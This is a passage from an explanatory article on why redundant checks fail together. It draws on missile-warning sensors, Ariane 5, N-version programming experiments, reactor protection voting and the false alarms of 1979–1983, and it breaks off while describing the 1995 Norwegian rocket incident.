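A real rocket, however, appears on both satellite and radar sensors whether or not it is part of an attack. The research organisation RAND warns that some events could produce genuine-seeming signs of a launch on both. Its examples are the spread of ballistic missiles and American plans to put conventional weapons on converted intercontinental missiles. Even if the sensors detected a missile correctly, people could mistake it for a nuclear attack.

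Suppose that 95% of each channel's false alarms involve no rocket and are independent of the other channel's, while the other 5% come from harmless rockets that look threatening on both. Both channels would then give a false alarm on about 0.06% of days, and about 85% of those shared alarms would involve a real rocket. Dual phenomenology would remove nearly all the false alarms that involve no rocket, but none of those caused by harmless rockets.

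Radar can do somewhat better than in this example, because it can show that a rocket is heading for orbit or an empty stretch of ocean, but it cannot show whether a warhead is nuclear. Some of the missing information has to come from outside the sensors. For instance, the 2011 instruction puts planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category of domestic events, and someone needs the launch schedule to identify them.

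Two sensors of the same type give weaker protection than two of different types. Under the instruction, coverage of a theatre of war is rated fully capable only if it is "stereo", meaning that two infrared satellites watch the area from different angles. The second angle helps locate a missile more precisely and could expose a reflection that is visible from only one direction. But the satellites rely on the same physics and may share ground software, so their β is probably higher than that of a satellite and a radar.

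Two copies of one report give no more protection against a false alarm than one copy does. The American system sends the same sensor data over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy. Otherwise, a single mistaken report might look like two that agreed.

Dual phenomenology also works only where both types of sensor have coverage. The instruction rates a type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. If infrared and radar each covered exactly 75% and their gaps did not overlap, both would be rated green even though only half the area had coverage from both. A strict two-sensor rule would miss every attack from the other half, while accepting one sensor there would bring back the false-alarm rate of a single sensor.

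### The cost of waiting for radar

Agreement takes time because radar sees the missile later. Suppose that a country's leaders want to launch their own missiles before the attacker's arrive, and that the order must go out five minutes before impact. These invented timings show what they lose by waiting:

| Incoming weapon | Flight time | Satellite report | Radar report | Time to decide after satellite report | Time to decide after both |
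|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | Minute 2 | Minute 12 | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Missile from a nearby submarine | 12 minutes | Minute 2 | Minute 5 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | 30 minutes | Minute 2 | Minute 28 | 23 minutes | None |

For the glide vehicle, the two-sensor rule fails even if both sensors work perfectly, because confirmation arrives three minutes after the deadline. Hruby and Miller suggest that dual phenomenology for such weapons might rely on two different types of sensor in space. That could speed up confirmation, but two space-based sensors might share more causes of failure than a satellite and a ground radar do.

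A launch-on-warning policy creates the deadline, because the country plans to fire its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. The less time leaders would have left after a radar report, the stronger the case for acting on the satellite report alone. If the prior probability of attack is one in 1,000, leaders who did so would be acting on a 9% chance of attack. An independent radar report could have raised that chance to 90% or shown that the alarm was probably false.

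A country that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, perhaps on submarines, can wait for radar to confirm a warning. It can even wait for the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which the American system also has. Those sensors give much stronger confirmation, but only after the first weapons have exploded.

Hruby and Miller describe a compromise in which the system could warn leaders at once if observers have seen launch preparations at a site and a satellite then detects a launch from it. Leaders could begin conferring while the radars looked for the missile, and change their plans if no confirmation came. This saves time safely as long as nobody gives an irreversible order before the radar report. But crews also prepare for tests and satellite launches, so the preparations and the heat signal could both come from the same harmless rocket.

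A broken radar is harder to interpret in a crisis, because an attacker would have good reason to disable it. If commanders treated a radar failure as a sign of attack, a false satellite report and an ordinary radar fault would together satisfy a rule meant to require two detections. Suppose the radar is out of service on 2% of days, in addition to the 1% on which it gives a false report. The chance of a false alarm would triple, from 0.01% to 0.03%, even if the two channels were independent.

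The 2011 instruction also lets commanders relax a smaller check. In peacetime, operators at the stations that warn troops overseas must take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. During a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. The second action protects only against slips, because the same operator takes both. Dropping it saves a moment but makes an accidental report more likely when its recipients have the most reason to believe it.

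## Why redundant checks fail together

If two computers run the same rules, one can take over when the other breaks down, but neither can catch a mistake in the rules. Both apply the wrong rule to the same data and reach the same wrong answer. A second copy of the toy warning system, for example, would also record the burning pipeline as a possible launch. Pressing a release button twice has a similar weakness, because the second press cannot correct a mistaken report.

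### The backup on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds after engine ignition. It carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that both had stopped for the same reason.

The software came from Ariane 4 with few changes. One of its calculations converted a figure related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the figure stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the figure exceeded the limit after about 37 seconds. The backup unit stopped, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later. With no working unit to switch to, the main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung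 the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It could destroy the rocket only because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. The backup failed to help, and the designers' reliance on it was why a healthy unit shut down. If the units had kept sending their best estimates, as the Board recommended for future flights, the rocket might well have survived.

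Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four, partly to limit the computer's workload, and left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or wide margins made them safe. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned path. Both units contained the same assumption, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

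### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs, a method called N-version programming. The usual estimates of its benefit assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a program much like a warning system. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

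Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been tested several million times.

The individual versions were reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations too high. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one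 such case would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. An engineer who used the Irvine version as a check would never have got the right answer from it when the Virginia version was wrong, but might still have noticed a problem if the two gave different wrong answers.

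Voting in groups of three versions reduced the average failure rate to 0.004%, about 18 times lower than that of a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower than that of a single version.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases, although the specification was clear. But a shared mistake did not always cause many shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its figures. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of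 it.

The experiment may be too optimistic for warning rules, because it tested programs written separately to the same rules. If a specification overlooked the moon, 27 programs that followed it perfectly could all report the moon as a missile. The results also do not show how often voting would have prevented a false alarm or a miss, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and only one of those was the decision to launch.

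### Inputs that are hard for every author

Programmers can fail together without ever communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by letting the difficulty of the task vary from one input to another. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. If two programmers are a random choice from that population, the chance that both their versions fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

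P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and that each of the remaining 1% causes 10% of versions to fail. A single version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0001% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times higher.

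In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs. A majority vote of five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but it would cut the rate more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varied across inputs, because they had no measurements of it.

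If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. When each version has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large group almost always fails. The rising moon may have been an input of this kind in 1960. If most designers would have overlooked it, a vote among several separately designed radar programs would have been more likely to report an attack than one program alone.

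Developing each version by a deliberately different method can help more than just developing the versions separately. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to such versions and finds that they are less likely to fail simultaneously. If one method has trouble with reflected sunlight and another with short-burning rockets, their errors will fall on different inputs. Two such versions could even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

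### The critics and a second experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also run their own tests, and that the students' programs failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. More testing might have removed some shared faults, but there was no evidence that it would have removed the dependence. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

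Counting identical faults is the wrong way to measure how often programs fail together. The cosine mistake shows that programs can share a fault and rarely fail together because of it, and Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults could cause many joint failures. The critics also relied on such a count from a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which only one pair of identical faults was found among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson add that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

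Another dispute was over what counts as failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which gives no result has also failed. Who is right depends on what happens when the versions disagree. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if they differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the control system for the flaps and slats, and the crew could still land safely. Missile warning has no such safe default, because staying silent risks missing an attack and raising the alarm risks a false alarm. A disagreement can alert an analyst, but this helps only if there is time to investigate.

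*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a second experiment, in which NASA and four universities produced 20 versions of another program. According to Knight and Leveson, the team included one of their critics and also found that failures were not independent. Three-version voting still reduced the average failure rate 30-fold, from 0.6% to 0.02%.

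Both experiments used student programmers and fairly small programs, so the size of the effect in professional systems is uncertain. There is much less doubt that engineers should measure whether versions fail independently instead of assuming it. This matters in practice again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. However, versions from similar models may share errors.

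### How an extra check can backfire

So far, redundancy has mostly helped less than expected, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it can also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He described three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

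Sagan calls common-cause failure "common-mode error". Among guards, the cause could be an insider who helps the attackers, and every new recruit adds a chance of hiring one. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among 20 would probably make little difference. There is good evidence that common causes defeat redundancy in machines. John Downer, who studied the role of redundancy in aviation regulation, describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that began losing power from all four engines in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. This incident does not show that four engines were worse than one. Ariane 5 is better evidence that redundancy can do harm, because its designers allowed each of two redundant units to shut down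 on the assumption that the other would still work.

Social shirking means that people leave a check to someone else. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the first one's identification. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that the second pilot could not see clearly and said only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

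One accident cannot show how common or how strong shirking is, and Bunn points out that no public data do so for guards. Sagan's model starts with a guard who is 75% effective and assumes that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies it by 0.85 each time. If the guards' chances of success are otherwise independent, the two assumptions give very different results:

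| Number of guards | Group effectiveness, subtracting 15 points | Group effectiveness, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Both models include shirking, but a large guard force becomes useless only in Sagan's. Bunn finds the other, multiplicative model more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not expect those forces to become useless. He suggests using mock attacks to measure the effect of shirking, though guards may shirk less when they know they are being watched.

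Overcompensation occurs when people take more risk because a system seems safer. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for only two of Sagan's mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. The result is weak evidence against overcompensation, since a simulation's findings depend on the behaviour its author builds in. The debate over N-version programming offers some evidence for it. Avizienis suggested that voting could allow "less investment" in checking each version, and Knight and Leveson cite a proposal to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. If cheaper development had made each version in their experiment fail 20 times as often, a three-version vote could easily have been less reliable than one of the original programs. A government could make a similar mistake with missile warning if it trusted a two-sensor rule enough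 to shorten the time for human review.

### Perrow's argument from complexity

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. "Interactive complexity" is his term for the way failures can combine as no designer expected, and he treats it as a property of the whole system (passages reproduced on the blog How We Learn Reading Room, 2022). In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Adding redundancy to a system with both properties could make accidents more likely, because every spare part brings more connections and rules for switching between parts.

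Ariane 5 fits this account well. Another computer read one unit's diagnostic message as flight data, and nobody had time to correct the error. Farnam Street, another blog, gives the example of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. The 1966 accident melted some of the fuel. But the device was an added safety feature, not a second copy of an existing part, so the example supports Perrow's concern about complexity better than it supports a general case against redundancy.

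Such examples cannot test the theory, because investigators can find unexpected interactions after almost any serious accident. A better test would compare similar systems with more and less redundancy. The two software experiments come close to this, and voting made failures much rarer in both. However, their figures exclude failures of the voting mechanism, which is an added part that can itself fail.

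Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records see redundancy more favourably. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists multiple independent channels among the conditions for reliability, along with constant training and learning from near misses. The two schools disagree more about whether organisations can keep channels independent for years than about machinery. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) objects that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove unnecessary parts. The Ariane inquiry's first recommendation was to switch off the useless calculation after lift-off, which would have prevented the accident and simplified the system.

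### Voting in reactor protection

Reactor protection systems are a better example of the benefits of redundancy. They monitor quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shut the reactor down if any of them passes a limit. Many have four channels and require a shutdown signal from at least two.

Suppose each of four channels gives a false signal once a year and technicians take eight hours to clear it. If any one channel could shut the reactor down, there would be four false shutdowns a year. With 2-out-of-4 voting, a second channel would have to give a false signal within the same eight hours, which would happen about once in 91 years. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing, and any two of the remaining three can still shut the reactor down. American reactors now average less than one unplanned shutdown each per year from all causes, including real faults,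 so false signals must cause fewer still.

The same voting makes misses rare only if the channels don't share a cause of failure. If each channel has a 1% chance of missing an emergency and the four fail independently, the chance that at least three miss it together is 0.0004%. But if one in 100 channel failures comes from a cause that disables all four, the chance of a system failure rises by 0.01 percentage points. Shared causes would then account for 1% of channel failures and about 96% of system failures. A published common-cause share therefore means little unless it is clear whether it counts channel failures or system failures. The true share is also hard to estimate because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has sparse data.

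Voting also cannot protect against failures in the equipment that carries out its decision. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system correctly ordered a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same time. The two breakers had the same design and history of poor maintenance.

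In 1984 the NRC required pressurised-water reactors to have equipment, separate and different from the protection system, that would start the emergency water supply and stop the turbine if that system failed. The rule covers only equipment after the sensors' output, so the two systems may still share sensors. For digital protection systems, NRC policy since 1993 has required an analysis of what would happen if a software fault disabled every channel. If the fault could remove a vital function, the plant generally needs a different way to perform it. NRC guidance distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software.

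Missile warning systems can use this approach, but probably not with the same confidence. A false reactor shutdown costs money but leaves the reactor safe, so designers can let any two of four channels trigger one. A false warning of nuclear attack could do far more harm, and a government cannot make itself safe by assuming that every warning is real.

### What makes a second check informative

A second check is most useful if it rarely errs when the first has erred. In the earlier warning example, agreement from an independent channel multiplied the odds of an attack by 95. If that channel instead gave a false report in half the cases where the first did, its agreement would less than double the odds, even if its overall error rate were unchanged.

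Designers can make shared errors less likely by changing five features of the second check:

| What differs | An error it can expose | An error that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Sunlight that looks like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor | A harmless rocket that both sensors detect |
| Data path | Test data or corruption in one feed | A wrong rule applied to two accurate feeds |
| Rules | A bad threshold or a missing exception | A case that neither team considered |
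| Maintainers | A faulty update or poor servicing | A mistake in a manual that both teams use |
| Incentives | A reviewer's habit of agreeing with the first report | An honest mistake that both reviewers make |

Using different sensors gives little extra protection against false alarms if they feed the same faulty computer. The same is true of using different computers if their programs follow the same specification, so the work on rules has to be separated before programming begins. One team could write rules to recognise a missile, while another lists harmless events that might look like one and writes rules to identify them. Maintaining two rule sets takes more work, because a new weapon or a change in data format may require updates to both. The teams should not simply copy each other's corrections, because the rule sets would gradually become alike.

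Incentives matter most when a person does the second check. A reviewer who sees the first verdict and gets blamed for delays has good reason to agree with it. An organisation could ask for the second verdict before revealing the first, and reward reviewers for finding errors it has planted.

Engineers can also measure part of the overlap from past errors. If a radar detected nothing threatening during 40 known false reports from a satellite, the chance that it would share an error of that kind is probably below about 7%. This limit applies only to similar errors, so 40 false reports caused by sunlight would be of almost no use for estimating how often a harmless rocket could mislead both sensors.

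## What redundant checks did in documented missile-warning false alarms

The public records of four missile-warning false alarms are detailed enough to show which checks repeated an error and which exposed it. The United States had two, in November 1979 and June 1980, the Soviet Union had one in September 1983, and Russia had one in January 1995. None led to a launch. The evidence is best for the American alarms, because Congress investigated them and the government later declassified memos that officials wrote within days. Public knowledge of the other two comes largely from interviews that participants gave years later.

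### How American officers graded a warning

In 1980, missile warnings went to four American command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. If the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts conferred. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe three levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and give official counts for each.

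| Conference | What it meant | Who took part | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Sensors had picked something up, or operators were reconfiguring them, but nothing looked threatening | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | A detection might threaten North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | A threat seemed possible, and commanders could start protecting their forces | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
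| Missile attack | The threat persisted | All senior officials, including the president | 0, then or earlier |

In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The yearly figures NORAD released for 1977 to 1984 add up to 20,784 routine conferences and 1,152 about possible threats. Conferences about possible threats peaked at 255 in 1983.

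The satellites' software compared each heat source with stored signatures of Soviet missiles, but other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Officers sorted out the results by hand about seven times a day, mostly because designers had deliberately kept the system sensitive so that it would not miss a launch.

The counts leave out false information sent by computers or communications equipment, which caused the two best-known American alarms. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

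Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile from a submarine. Odom (1979), military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, told his superior in the White House in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar had reported the missile "with high confidence" and predicted that it would land in the sea about 280 km off the coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), which published new records of the incident, quotes him as wondering how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

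The other real objects were Soviet missiles, launched near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 during troop training. One missile's predicted landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll. A second sensor would probably only have confirmed the launch, so officers had to wait for the missile's path to become clearer.

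### The four alarms in outline

The other two conferences concerned the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. This table sets them beside the Soviet and Russian alarms.

| | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Simulated attack data in NORAD's live computers | A faulty chip that altered NORAD's outgoing messages | Sunlight that looked like rocket exhaust to a Soviet satellite | A research rocket launched from Norway |
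| Checks that shared the error | Other command posts' displays of NORAD data | Other command posts' displays of NORAD data | The software's confidence checks on the satellite data | Further radar detections of the same rocket |
| Checks that did not | Direct reports from satellites and radars | Direct reports, and NORAD's own screens | Ground radars and, in part, human judgement | The rocket's later path, and satellites watching American missile fields |
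| Minutes elapsed | Under 6, or 8 | A few to recognise the error, 32 to end the conference | About 5 to a judgement, and 15 to 23 to confirmation | About 8 |
| Who stopped it | Duty officers in conference | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov | Senior Russian officers |

### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was running test software on its own computers when data from a simulated Soviet attack somehow crossed to the live displays of its warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives this account and calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

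The simulated missiles appeared at NORAD, at SAC and in the Pentagon, so the warning did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. It also looked like a plausible attack because the simulation had been written to look like one. But the command posts' displays all drew on the same computers at NORAD, so one display did not confirm another.

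SAC and the Pentagon could also receive some data directly from the sensors, and those links exposed the error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski to send on (*NORAD False Alarm*). The warning satellites and radars were both working. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute, and the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

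The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a longer time than Brown. It says that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD expressed confidence that no attack was under way. Perhaps Brown timed the conference's judgement and the Foundation timed NORAD's formal assessment. A 2020 National Security Archive headline says that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. That is hard to reconcile with either account, and the headline may be missing the word "no".

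Accounts also disagree about how American forces reacted. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, although fighters and the president's emergency aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown's denial for November is probably reliable, even though he had an interest in sounding reassuring, because seven months later he openly reported that SAC crews had started their engines in another false alarm.

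The most famous story about the November alarm may actually describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Brzezinski with news of 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Newspapers at the time reported that the November alarm happened mid-morning in Washington, whereas the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also resembles the June fault, which filled displays with 2s and 0s. But Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November, so he or Brzezinski may have merged memories of the two alarms.

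NORAD had known that testing on the live computers was risky. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test system and that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid for a test facility away from the command post. The facility cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

Brown wrote in November 1979 that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by requiring that everyone concerned be warned before the test computer was connected to the main system. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the live system as real data twice the following March. On 5 March, software at a new radar site in the west matched a simulated target with a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in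 Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. The new rule had not kept test data out of the live system, but it had made them easier to recognise. Officers recognised both errors immediately, partly because the participants in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, and no forces reacted.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open, so that a real warning would not be lost. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, which turned the line checks into false attack warnings.

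The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence on 3 June:

1. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200.
2. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles that seemed to come from the northern warning radars.
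4. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference.
5. The Pentagon's display then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
6. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Officers had concluded that the data were wrong long before the alert ended. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different things. Only the first of these would have helped much in November 1979, when the fault showed a coherent attack on every display. A fault that put the same plausible number on every display would have been harder to recognise than the random 2s.

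NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because the data reached them by another route. This made NORAD a useful independent check when SAC telephoned, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The independent checks had a gap. The satellites and the new coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, but other sensors, including the northern radars at Thule and its sister stations, sent data only to NORAD. To check the 2,020 missiles that those northern radars had supposedly detected, SAC had to rely on NORAD or the satellites. If a fault had affected NORAD while the satellite link was down, SAC would have had much less information to check the warning against.

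The Pentagon duty officer moved the discussion up to a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. But this automatically prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that the alarm was false. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated says that the president's emergency aircraft also taxied into position, but the senior watch officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

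Engineers installed a software trap to catch the error if it recurred, then returned NORAD's computers to their 3 June configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault returned, the trap failed to stop it, and SAC crews started their engines again. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote that afternoon, puts it below that level. Brown's memo and NORAD's timeline match Odom's account, so the senators' total of four is probably right.

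Brown also told Carter that on 28 May the same equipment had caused 2,020 missiles to be displayed at SAC for six seconds. That was too brief for anyone to react, and the public learned of the incident only decades later.

NORAD's simplest repair, and probably its most effective, was to stop testing its lines with blank attack warnings and instead send messages that reported only the state of the line. It also gave its officers a display of outgoing messages, and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software until engineers had checked the main system. Budura (1980) records in the NORAD paper *3/6 June False Indications* that SAC would no longer raise its alert on NORAD's computer data alone, but would wait for NORAD's assessment or for data directly from the sensors.

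That last change moved SAC towards requiring two reports instead of one before it acted, which left its bombers less time to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack if erroneous data had arrived just before it. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

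Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received the signals. Soviet investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds, which had lined up with the satellite's view of an American missile field.

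The satellites' designers had tried to prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the satellites looked across the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would appear against dark space. This viewing angle greatly reduced reflections from clouds, but a rare alignment of sun, satellite and cloud could still produce one.

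Petrov or his superiors had three kinds of check available, which varied widely in how independent they were. The first was the computer's own verification. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels, and that this one had passed them all. The system gave the launch its highest reliability rating. But every level processed data from the same satellite, so passing all of them may have been little better evidence than passing one.

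Human observers provided a partly independent check when specialists watching the satellite's images told Petrov that they could see no missile. They were using the same satellite, so they could have missed a launch that showed up poorly in its images, but they did not depend on the rule that had classified the light as a launch. Petrov, who reported a false alarm, also had reasons from outside the satellite system to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable.

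Ground radars were the only fully separate sensors, and they detected nothing. But they could not have detected missiles from American silos until roughly halfway through a half-hour flight, so Petrov had to make his judgement before the radars could confirm it.

Accounts differ on the timing and on how much depended on Petrov. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the *Washington Post* in 1999, wrote that Petrov decided after about five minutes and called the decision a gut feeling. In the BBC interview, Petrov said that he was never completely sure, and that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing had happened. These times are compatible if he reported after about five minutes and stopped worrying after 23.

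Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. The mission had an interest in making the system look safe. But even if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors could have waited a few more minutes for the radars. Nobody outside the Soviet leadership knows whether they would have.

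### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site and climbed to more than 1,400 km. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the crew thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack.

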